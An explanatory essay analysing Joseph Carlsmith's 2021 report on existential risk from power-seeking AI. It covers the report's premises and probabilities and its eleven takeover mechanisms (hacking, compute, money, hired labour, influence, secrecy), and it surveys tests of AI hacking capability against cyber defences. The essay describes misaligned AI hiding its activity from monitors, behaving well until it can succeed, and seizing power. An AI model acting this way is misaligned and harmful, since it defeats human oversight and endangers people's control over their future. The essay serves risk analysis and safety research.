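# Carlsmith's 2021 account of how AI could gain power through existing institutions and infrastructure

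## Carlsmith's report and its six premises

In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a report on whether artificial intelligence that seeks power against its makers' wishes poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of an event that would drastically reduce the value of humanity's long-term future. He divided the argument into six premises, assigned a probability to each, and multiplied them to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070. The argument has become a standard statement of the case for concern. Even a critic, Thorstad (2026), calls it a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* before disputing one of the main claims it relies on.

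One part of the report describes how an AI system that wanted power would get it. Most of the routes Carlsmith lists use things society already has, such as computer networks, markets, hired labour, automated machinery and politics. How much those routes matter depends on their role in the larger argument.

### Origins and versions

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He joined full-time in early 2019, when the organisation was starting its Worldview Investigations team. Carlsmith recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the team's job was to examine and write down the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes, especially those about very powerful AI. One summary of the hypotheses under study was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and his report falls under the last.

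The team wanted the reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it, and then either accept it or say where it went wrong. Their model was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which publishes detailed accounts of how cost-effective anti-malarial bednets are. This aim helps explain why the report numbers its premises and puts a figure on each, which gives critics specific claims to dispute. The figures are Carlsmith's own. When he announced the draft in a post titled *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he called the views in it personal, rough and unstable, and said that they were not Open Philanthropy's institutional position.

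Carlsmith put the full report on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. In March 2023 he announced a version less than half as long, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access collection from Oxford University Press. Longtermism is, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The book's editors are Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, one of whom is also a critic of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith has moved to the AI company Anthropic. According to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he works there on the constitution for its model Claude, a document that sets out how the model should behave.

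### The systems in question

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls these APS systems.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. An APS system need not beat people at everything, so it can fall well short of superintelligence, and it can consist of many smaller programs working together. He deliberately set the bar low enough that dangerous systems would meet it, and accepted that some systems meeting it might not be very threatening.

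Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also qualifies because it plans its moves using a model of the game. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to further an objective of its own. Carlsmith makes no assumption about how a system works internally. A system counts as an agentic planner if treating it as a planner with objectives predicts its behaviour well enough.

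A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

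A system can have these properties even if its parts don't. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning: one program generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs plan strategically to run the company, though none of them is trying to do so on its own.

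### Why such a system might seek power

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that designers did not intend and that arises from problems with a system's objectives. It is more like an employee stealing from the firm than an employee giving a bad presentation. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, it has made a mistake, but its behaviour is not misaligned, because its objectives are in order.

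Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's future. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. People might suffer badly, but they could notice the fault and fix it, because the system does nothing to stop them. Carlsmith is concerned with misaligned power-seeking, in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, for instance by breaking into other computers to improve its calculations or by resisting attempts to take it off the grid. He calls a system PS-misaligned if it would behave this way on some physically possible input. The harm comes from systems that are practically PS-misaligned, meaning that they would do so on inputs they will in fact receive.

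Carlsmith links misaligned objectives to power-seeking through a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence. He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents reach many different objectives. A system with a faulty objective will therefore usually have some reason to seek power, even without malice or a desire to dominate, and a strategically aware planner can recognize that reason. Carlsmith takes a list of subgoals that serve almost any end from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drew on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro: continuing to exist, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

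Carlsmith's main experimental illustration is a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for controlling the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to do so, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The experiment shows that the incentive to control resources can shape behaviour in a very simple world. It provides little evidence about how hard the behaviour would be to train away because, as Carlsmith points out, nobody was trying to discourage it.

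Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and he lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Training might produce systems that never consider plans involving power, even when such plans would serve their objectives. Human behaviour is mixed evidence on whether agents seek power. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but Carlsmith thinks most would cross the street to collect a cheque for that amount. On this view, much of people's ordinary restraint comes from how hard it is to gain power, and gaining it could be easier for a very capable machine.

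Thorstad disputes the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them. He accepts that power would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to succeed, but agents care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Even a general tendency to pursue power would not be enough to support Carlsmith's conclusion, since most people pursue some power but hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. Thorstad says the argument needs a claim he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which is that a wide range of agents would probably seek power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

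Thorstad finds no good argument for a claim that strong. Developers may well reward the wrong thing, or train a system whose goals carry over badly to new situations, but the known examples are small and often involve very simple programs, such as an agent that learned to hoard keys when it should have been opening chests. By contrast, he gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He also examines mathematical theorems about power-seeking, chiefly one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and concludes that they don't establish the claim either.

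The distinction between wanting some power and wanting a catastrophic amount of it is a good one, and Carlsmith's definition of instrumental convergence overlooks it. The GPT-4o exchange is weaker evidence. Carlsmith had already argued that a sophisticated system will understand what people want from it whether or not its objectives lead it to act that way, so a sound answer about tumours shows more about the model's understanding than about its motives. Thorstad also demands somewhat more than Carlsmith needs. Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment concerns the combined effect of all misaligned power-seeking, and many systems could together disempower humanity even if none of them wanted power over the whole world. Those systems would still have to care very little about how their gains harmed humanity, and Thorstad is right that a flaw in their objectives does not establish that.

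### The premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith assigns each premise a conditional probability, which is how likely he thinks the premise is if all the earlier ones are true. He calls these probabilities credences, meaning degrees of personal confidence.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
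| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in misaligned ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars). | 65% | 14% |
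| 5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.051.

The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any physically possible conditions. He is much less sure that it would be difficult to build one that behaves well under the conditions it will actually encounter, because developers can limit what it is able to do and monitor what it does, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before release. He has some doubts about the second premise because collections of specialised programs might do most of the valuable work without forming a strategic planner, which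 would leave little reason to build one.

Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had most in mind. A known weakness of multiplying probabilities is that adding steps tends to lower the answer, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. As a partial check, he restated the case in three premises and again arrived at about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that reach the same end without satisfying every premise, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for them.

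In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not revise the six separate credences, so it is unclear from the note which of them had changed. In his 2025 post about joining Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That probability has no 2070 deadline and is not broken down into the six premises, so it is not strictly an update of the earlier estimate.

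### The fifth premise

Carlsmith discusses the routes to power under the fifth premise. By that stage, the argument assumes that deployed systems have already sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. The fifth premise concerns whether the problem keeps growing until people have permanently lost control. Some of the same routes must already have worked to a degree for the fourth premise to hold, since no system could do that much damage without money, access or influence of some kind. But a trillion dollars of damage is far short of total disempowerment. Carlsmith cites one estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. His list of eleven factors and mechanisms bears on whether AI systems could go from causing that first trillion dollars of damage to disempowering people entirely.

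Raising Carlsmith's credence in the fifth premise from 40% to 80%, with the other five held fixed, would double his overall estimate to about 10%, while lowering the credence to 10% would reduce the estimate to just over 1%. The 40% assumes that precautions have already failed on a large scale, so it is not the chance that an AI system could overpower society as things stand.

The damage leads to disempowerment only if people fail at what Carlsmith calls correction, which means noticing that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from gaining or keeping that power. Correction can be trivial, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith thinks humanity's efforts might well be enough, but he does not consider this guaranteed.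 A system's success depends on its opposition as well as its own ability, and he expects the opposition to improve, partly because defenders will have AI of their own.

Carlsmith gives equal attention to what Bostrom calls unipolar outcomes, in which one AI system takes over the world, and to multipolar outcomes, in which many actors or systems have comparable power and none dominates. Earlier writing often pictured the unipolar kind. Carlsmith compares humans in a multipolar world to chimpanzees today, who have lost control of their future even though no one person or government rules the earth. If nearly all the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth, he thinks the human position would be tenuous no matter how fiercely those systems competed with one another.

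A multipolar world could also lead to outcomes less severe than the one in the fifth premise. People might fail to remove some misaligned systems, or decide that removing them wasn't worth it, and settle for sharing power with them. Carlsmith considers this possible but doubts that it would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and, if left in place, would have chances to gain it.

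## What the report says about society's weak points

Deployed AI systems that sought power in misaligned ways would compete for it with people and with each other. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists eleven "factors and mechanisms" that could affect who wins. He warns that any such list is speculative, incomplete and a little "science-fiction-y", and that a real case would probably involve things nobody can foresee.

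### The eleven mechanisms

Carlsmith does not sort the items, but they play two roles. Most are means of gaining power, or something a system could exchange for power. Secrecy and coordination are better understood as conditions of success, because they affect how well an attempt goes whichever means the system uses. Capability enhancement is both, since a new skill is useful in itself and makes the other means easier to use.

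| Mechanism | What it covers | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | Improving existing abilities or gaining new ones | Both |
| Secrecy | Hiding activities from people who would try to stop them | Condition |
| Hacking | Breaking into computers to take money, information, computing power or control of machinery | Means |
| Compute | Getting computing power to run more copies, run faster or train new AI systems | Means |
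| Financial resources | Stealing, investing, selling goods and services, or influencing wealthy people | Means |
| Automated infrastructure | Controlling factories, laboratories, vehicles, power grids and weapons that need little human labour | Means |
| Human labour | Getting people to do things through pay, promises, persuasion or threats | Means |
| Social influence | Swaying politics, law and research, or weakening institutions that might respond | Means |
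| Technology development | Inventing or improving computer hardware, manufacturing methods and weapons | Means |
| Coordination | Sharing information and acting together, among copies of one system or among different systems | Condition |
| Destructive capacity | Being able to kill, coerce or confine people on a large scale, or to threaten it | Means |

An AI system can use one of these items to get another. It can rent computing power with money, run more copies of itself on that computing power, and earn more money with those copies. It can also use one item to make up for the lack of another. For example, a system that controls few robots can pay people to do its physical work.

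Few of the routes require violence. Carlsmith includes destructive capacity because destruction and threats are obvious ways to disempower people, but he thinks a system could rely mainly on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. A misaligned system might also avoid some of the routes, because training could remove its tendency to harm people directly and still leave it seeking power in other ways.

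### What Carlsmith took from Bostrom

The list draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a set of "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives six of them, along with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
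- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Five of Bostrom's six skills have close counterparts among Carlsmith's mechanisms. Carlsmith has no separate entry for strategizing, presumably because his definition of an APS system already includes planning and strategic awareness. He adds entries for computing power, automated machinery, human labour and secrecy, which Bostrom mostly treats as things a skilled system would obtain or do along the way. Unlike Bostrom's list of skills, much of Carlsmith's list concerns conditions outside the system, such as how many factories run without workers and how closely banks watch their customers, and people can change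 many of these conditions.

Carlsmith's account also requires less ability from the AI system than Bostrom's does. Bostrom wrote that a full-blown superintelligence would greatly excel at all six tasks. He allowed for AI systems with uneven skills, but he thought that a system with one strong skill, such as AI research, might use it to acquire the others. In his takeover scenario, the system improves itself until it has every superpower, prepares in secret, and then acts openly. Carlsmith's APS system can also be uneven, but it may never be able to acquire the skills it lacks. Self-improvement is one of his eleven items, and he does not assume that it leads to an explosion of ability.

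An AI system with uneven abilities would depend on the routes to power that suited its strengths. If it were excellent at persuasion but mediocre at hacking, it would gain little from badly protected computers unless it could persuade someone to let it in. Carlsmith adds that even a system far better than the best individual workers might not beat the best human organisations, which would have the best available technology, including AI that does what its users want.

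The step from intelligence to power is open to dispute even for Bostrom's stronger system. The reading-group guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had argued that humans came to dominate other animals through a relatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis pointed out that much larger increases earlier in evolution had not produced similar dominance. Bostrom also expected a supercomputer to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse.

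Carlsmith also concedes that greater intelligence doesn't always bring power. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. His definition of an APS system partly avoids this problem because it refers to tasks that confer power and doesn't claim that intelligence in general does.

### The argument step by step

Carlsmith does not set out a separate argument from capability to power, but his definition and his list together imply one:

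1. Some tasks give significant power in today's world to whoever performs them very well.
2. An APS system performs at least some of these tasks better than the best humans.
3. The markets, networks and institutions that reward those tasks are open to whoever performs them, including an AI system.
4. An APS system could therefore gain significant power, unless something closes the routes.

The first step is easy to accept, since companies and governments pay heavily for good science, engineering and strategy. The second is true by definition. The third is the most doubtful, and Carlsmith never states it as a premise.

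Several of his examples are ways of getting around limits on who may take part. A system without a legal identity could operate through a shell company or impersonate a human, and one without hands could hire people. These methods make the third step more plausible. But while a human strategist can hold office, own a company and sign contracts, an AI system would have to get those advantages through people who already had them, and any of those people could cheat it, make mistakes or report it. Part of the power a human gains from a task therefore comes from legal standing and other people's trust, which an AI system could not get through better performance alone.

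Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised a difficulty with the second step when he reviewed Carlsmith's draft. His comments and Carlsmith's replies are in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Garfinkel observed that individual humans mostly don't perform tasks such as engineering from start to finish. For example, thousands of people with different skills, using many pieces of software, developed the International Space Station. An AI system that fully automated such work might be a large network of separate programs, and Garfinkel thought the study of institutions might then be a better guide to its behaviour than human psychology.

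Carlsmith agreed that individuals rarely do such tasks alone, and accepted that his abstractions might mislead here. He replied that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who tried to predict its behaviour by imagining a very large human would often be wrong. He did not want readers to conclude that a modular system would be safe, though both men were more optimistic about cases where a tendency to seek power emerged only from the parts interacting.

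### Why "advanced" refers to today's world

The words "in today's world" in the definition of advanced capability are deliberate. Garfinkel had suggested a simpler definition, in which an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. He thought this neatly captured the idea that developers may have to build systems that can work out how to seize power but choose not to.

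Carlsmith liked that description but kept his own definition, for two reasons. Garfinkel's version would include a program that could plan how to gain power when asked but had no objectives of its own. It would also leave out the possibility, which Carlsmith wanted to keep open, that by the time APS systems exist, everyone may have strengthened their defences so much that these systems gain little power, even though they would have been relatively powerful in 2021.

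Under Garfinkel's definition, a system would count as an APS system only if it had a good chance of gaining lasting power in the world it actually occupied, so calling it one would already settle much of the question about society's defences. Under Carlsmith's definition, the first premise is only that people can build a system able to do certain things well, and the fifth premise has to address whether doing them would still bring enough power to disempower humanity.

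The drawback of this definition is that some APS systems may not be dangerous, and Carlsmith admits that the power a task confers can change dramatically as society and technology change. He was less careful in a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, where he introduced advanced capability as meaning that systems are "powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong". He gave the fuller definition immediately afterwards, but a listener who remembered only the short version could easily think that APS systems are dangerous by definition.

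### A strong reading and a weak one

The list of mechanisms can support two different claims about society's susceptibility, meaning how much power a given level of capability would win against the defences of the time. The stronger claim is that society is highly susceptible, and a sufficiently capable system could use most of the mechanisms to gain power. The weaker claim is that the mechanisms exist, but how much power each would give a system depends on the opposition it meets.

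An article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on how an AI system might take power comes close to the strong reading. It describes seven techniques, nearly all of them on Carlsmith's list, but has no separate entries for secrecy or coordination. It says a highly capable system could probably "systematically hack almost any system on Earth". As evidence, it cites successful attacks by human hackers, which show that the defences of the time had serious holes but reveal little about defences built with AI's help. Elsewhere, the article allows for opposition, saying that better monitoring would make it harder for AI systems to deceive people.

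One reader of the article objected that a fast takeover would require almost unlimited knowledge. Nobody has data on how to subjugate all of humanity at once, the reader argued, so a system attempting it would make mistakes. A slow takeover would give other AI systems with different goals time to appear and interfere. Both points count against the strong reading but not the weak one, since neither shows that an AI system could not make money, hire people or break into computers.

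Carlsmith says he lists ways an AI could gain power partly to show that even a very capable system may face important constraints. He writes that getting from seeking power to having it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. He gives limits for many of the entries. Hacking has to succeed against the defences of its time, new technology may need laboratories and physical experiments, and the money a system can make depends on its competitors. He gives no such limit for social influence and coordination, although the same reasoning applies to them.

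The weak reading also fits Carlsmith's expectation that such systems will meet stronger opposition than they would have in 2021. He can imagine increasingly serious incidents, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, that people still manage to contain. In the 2022 talk he called going from serious failures to disempowering humanity "an extra step".

The weak reading offers limited reassurance, because Carlsmith's credence in that extra step is still 40% and he warns against ruling out strategies merely because people have not thought of them. He also notes that a strategically sophisticated system is less likely to attempt something that will probably fail. Strong defences might therefore lead such a system to behave well for a long time, and it would look much like a system that did not want power.

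On its own, though, the weak reading supports very few predictions, because it could be true whether nearly every route is open or nearly every route is closed. Estimating the danger would require comparing, for each route, what a system could do with what its opponents could do at the same date.

### Being capable and having power over others

For his point about opposition, Carlsmith cites the distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers" in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A supercapability is an enormous ability by present standards. Drexler uses Bostrom's definition of a superpower, which an agent has only if its ability in some area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. At most one agent can therefore have a particular superpower at any time. If two rival systems were equally good at hacking, neither would have the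 hacking superpower, even if both could easily have broken into the computers of 2019.

A superpower depends on what everyone else can do as well as on the system's own supercapabilities. Drexler concludes that even superintelligent agents with bad goals would not necessarily be able to take over a world that had prepared for them. He imagines defenders using AI of the same level to design attacks and countermeasures against each other in simulation, then putting the best defences in place before any dangerous agent appears. They would then watch for threatening physical capabilities and keep enough resources ready to block them.

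This would work only if defenders had AI of that level before the dangerous agents did, and had time to prepare without serious opposition. Drexler thinks this order is plausible because he expects advanced AI to arrive first as a collection of services that people direct. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* likewise calls AI "a resource, not an entity". He acknowledges that his sketch raises more questions than he can explore, including how governments and companies with different interests would agree on such a system. The sketch is a good reason to reject the inference that great capability leads to great power, but it gives little indication of whether people would prepare in time.

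Bostrom's definition of a superpower is also too demanding a test of Carlsmith's fifth premise. Suppose a hundred misaligned systems had roughly equal abilities. None would have a superpower, because none would exceed the rest of civilisation combined, yet together they could leave humans with no control over their future. For any one of these systems, the "rest of civilisation" includes the other ninety-nine, which might oppose it only to take the same power for themselves. The opposition that protects people comes from the institutions and AI systems that would act to keep humans in control, and these could be much weaker than everything a power-seeking system competes with.

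## Breaking into computer systems and staying undetected

Computers now control access to most of the things on Carlsmith's list. Banks keep money as entries in databases, companies rent out processing power over the internet, and software runs power grids and automated factories. A system that could break into new machines very easily would therefore have a more direct way to get money, information, computing power and machinery.

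Carlsmith notes that how useful this skill is depends on the defences of the time. A method that would have broken into half the company networks of 2021 is of little use once those companies have fixed the weakness. Tests of what AI systems can break into therefore mean little without also examining how defenders use the same technology.

### How a flaw becomes a break-in

Large programs contain many mistakes. Most cause nothing worse than a crash or a wrong answer, but some let an outsider make the program do things its owner never permitted, such as handing over data. A working method of using such a flaw is called an exploit, or a zero-day exploit if the software's maker doesn't have a fix yet. The first successful exploit usually gives an intruder only limited access, perhaps to one machine with an ordinary employee's permissions, and reaching anything valuable from there can take dozens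 more steps.

Defenders can stop an attack at four points. They can find the flaw before attackers do. The software's maker can write a patch to fix it. Each organisation that runs the software can then install the patch, but until it does, its systems remain vulnerable, even if the flaw is widely known. If an intruder still gets in, security staff or monitoring software can detect the intrusion and shut the intruder out.

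AI helps most obviously with the technical work of finding and fixing flaws. Installing the fixes depends on whether a hospital or water company has the staff and can tolerate taking its systems offline. Patches also don't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen or carelessly exposed password.

### How well AI systems attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models first completed expert-level hacking tasks in 2025. Such tasks typically require more than ten years' experience. Two years earlier, models had managed only tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience.

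AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. Testers give each model self-contained problems that involve finding and exploiting a weakness, then estimate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, which is nearly a threefold rise in a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold rise in a year.

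Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends and came close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. That is a small sample, and for most of the full set, AISI used experts' estimates of how long the tasks take instead of timing people. But AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, and models did better without the cap.

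Short problems leave out the long chain of steps in a real attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two older ranges, *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower*. Performance rose steadily as testers let the models use more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

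| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network, attacked in 32 steps | No active defences | Claude Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, attacked in 7 steps | No active defences | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | The network of a company doing sensitive research | Stronger controls and automated protection, but no security staff | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |

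The newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder than the other two. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's designers did not plant a way in for the models to find. They spent five months on it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Each model had one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems.

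OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes several ways the test differed from a real attack. Nobody was watching the network for intruders or responding to them. A set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off. The network was also small and had no real users or neglected old equipment. The lack of neglected equipment may have made the test harder than a real attack, because such equipment is often the easiest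 thing to break into. The result is strong evidence that AI can defeat good security practice when nobody responds, but it doesn't show how the same models would do against an alert security team.

Evidence about the best-protected targets is mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Yet AISI said its own results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can either develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

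Zero Energy is better evidence for the second ability than for the first. GPT-6 Astra may also be less good at handling unfamiliar flaws than familiar ones. It scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench but, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, 39% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Even so, a 39% success rate on recent flaws would be very useful to an attacker who could try many targets.

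AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. With safeguards on, OpenAI reports, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals mainly limit what human users can get from a model. Carlsmith is concerned with a system that seeks power for itself, so a test of what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse is more relevant to his account.

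Safeguards are also less effective on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. AISI found that the best ones trailed comparable closed models by about four or five months on its short cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations.

For much of 2026, real attacks did not increase as quickly as these abilities improved. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record rates of patching but no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers were using cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed for security testing. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

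Those attacks had people behind them, so they are not examples of misaligned power-seeking. But they show how many known weaknesses people have left unfixed, which a power-seeking system could also exploit. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI agents using models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems without anyone intending it, mostly by basic methods.

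### What defenders do with the same models

AI has also made flaws much faster to find and repair. NCSC head Richard Horne said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne still expected more attacks, because AI had also made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale.

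Defenders don't need the best model to benefit. When AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, every model found problems worth patching.

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program will never misbehave in some specified way, which searching for flaws one at a time can't do. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most software. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to write them for 123 open-source libraries, which are components that many programs reuse.

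The project began with fuzzing, a common way to test a program by feeding it huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned existing fuzzing tests into statements about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. Claude then proved the statements for the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

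EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 specified starting points for tests and to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary servers use. They don't cover code that those tests never reach. Each proof guarantees only that a program finishes without crashing, mishandling memory or failing one of its own built-in checks, so a program could meet that standard and still show one customer's records to another. The proofs rule out an important class of flaws in part of the world's shared software, but they don't protect against a stolen password or a badly configured network.

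The mathematics that software uses to keep information secret can also have flaws. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

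Mathematical weaknesses like these can be harder to fix than ordinary bugs, because organisations may have to replace the cryptographic method itself. The post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, already offer a replacement based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less expertise and may take longer.

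In this case, the first people to learn of the weaknesses wanted them repaired. A successful defence needs such people to find out first, but here that depended on who was running the models and on the models' findings reaching them. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States also do such research.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks the balance currently favours attackers because they can use AI more freely than defenders can. This is plausible partly because an attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something on a victim's network, while a defender's agent could shut down the business it is supposed to protect. AI can write a patch in minutes, but the organisation still has to decide whether it is safe to install.

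### Secrecy

A break-in gives an AI system lasting power only if nobody discovers and reverses it. Carlsmith expects many institutions to be watching for unauthorised activity:

- Banks check their customers' identities and look for payments that suggest theft or money laundering.
- Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, keep track of who is paying and how much each customer uses.
- Employers record which accounts open which files.
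- States have police, tax authorities and intelligence agencies, and they license the handling of dangerous materials.

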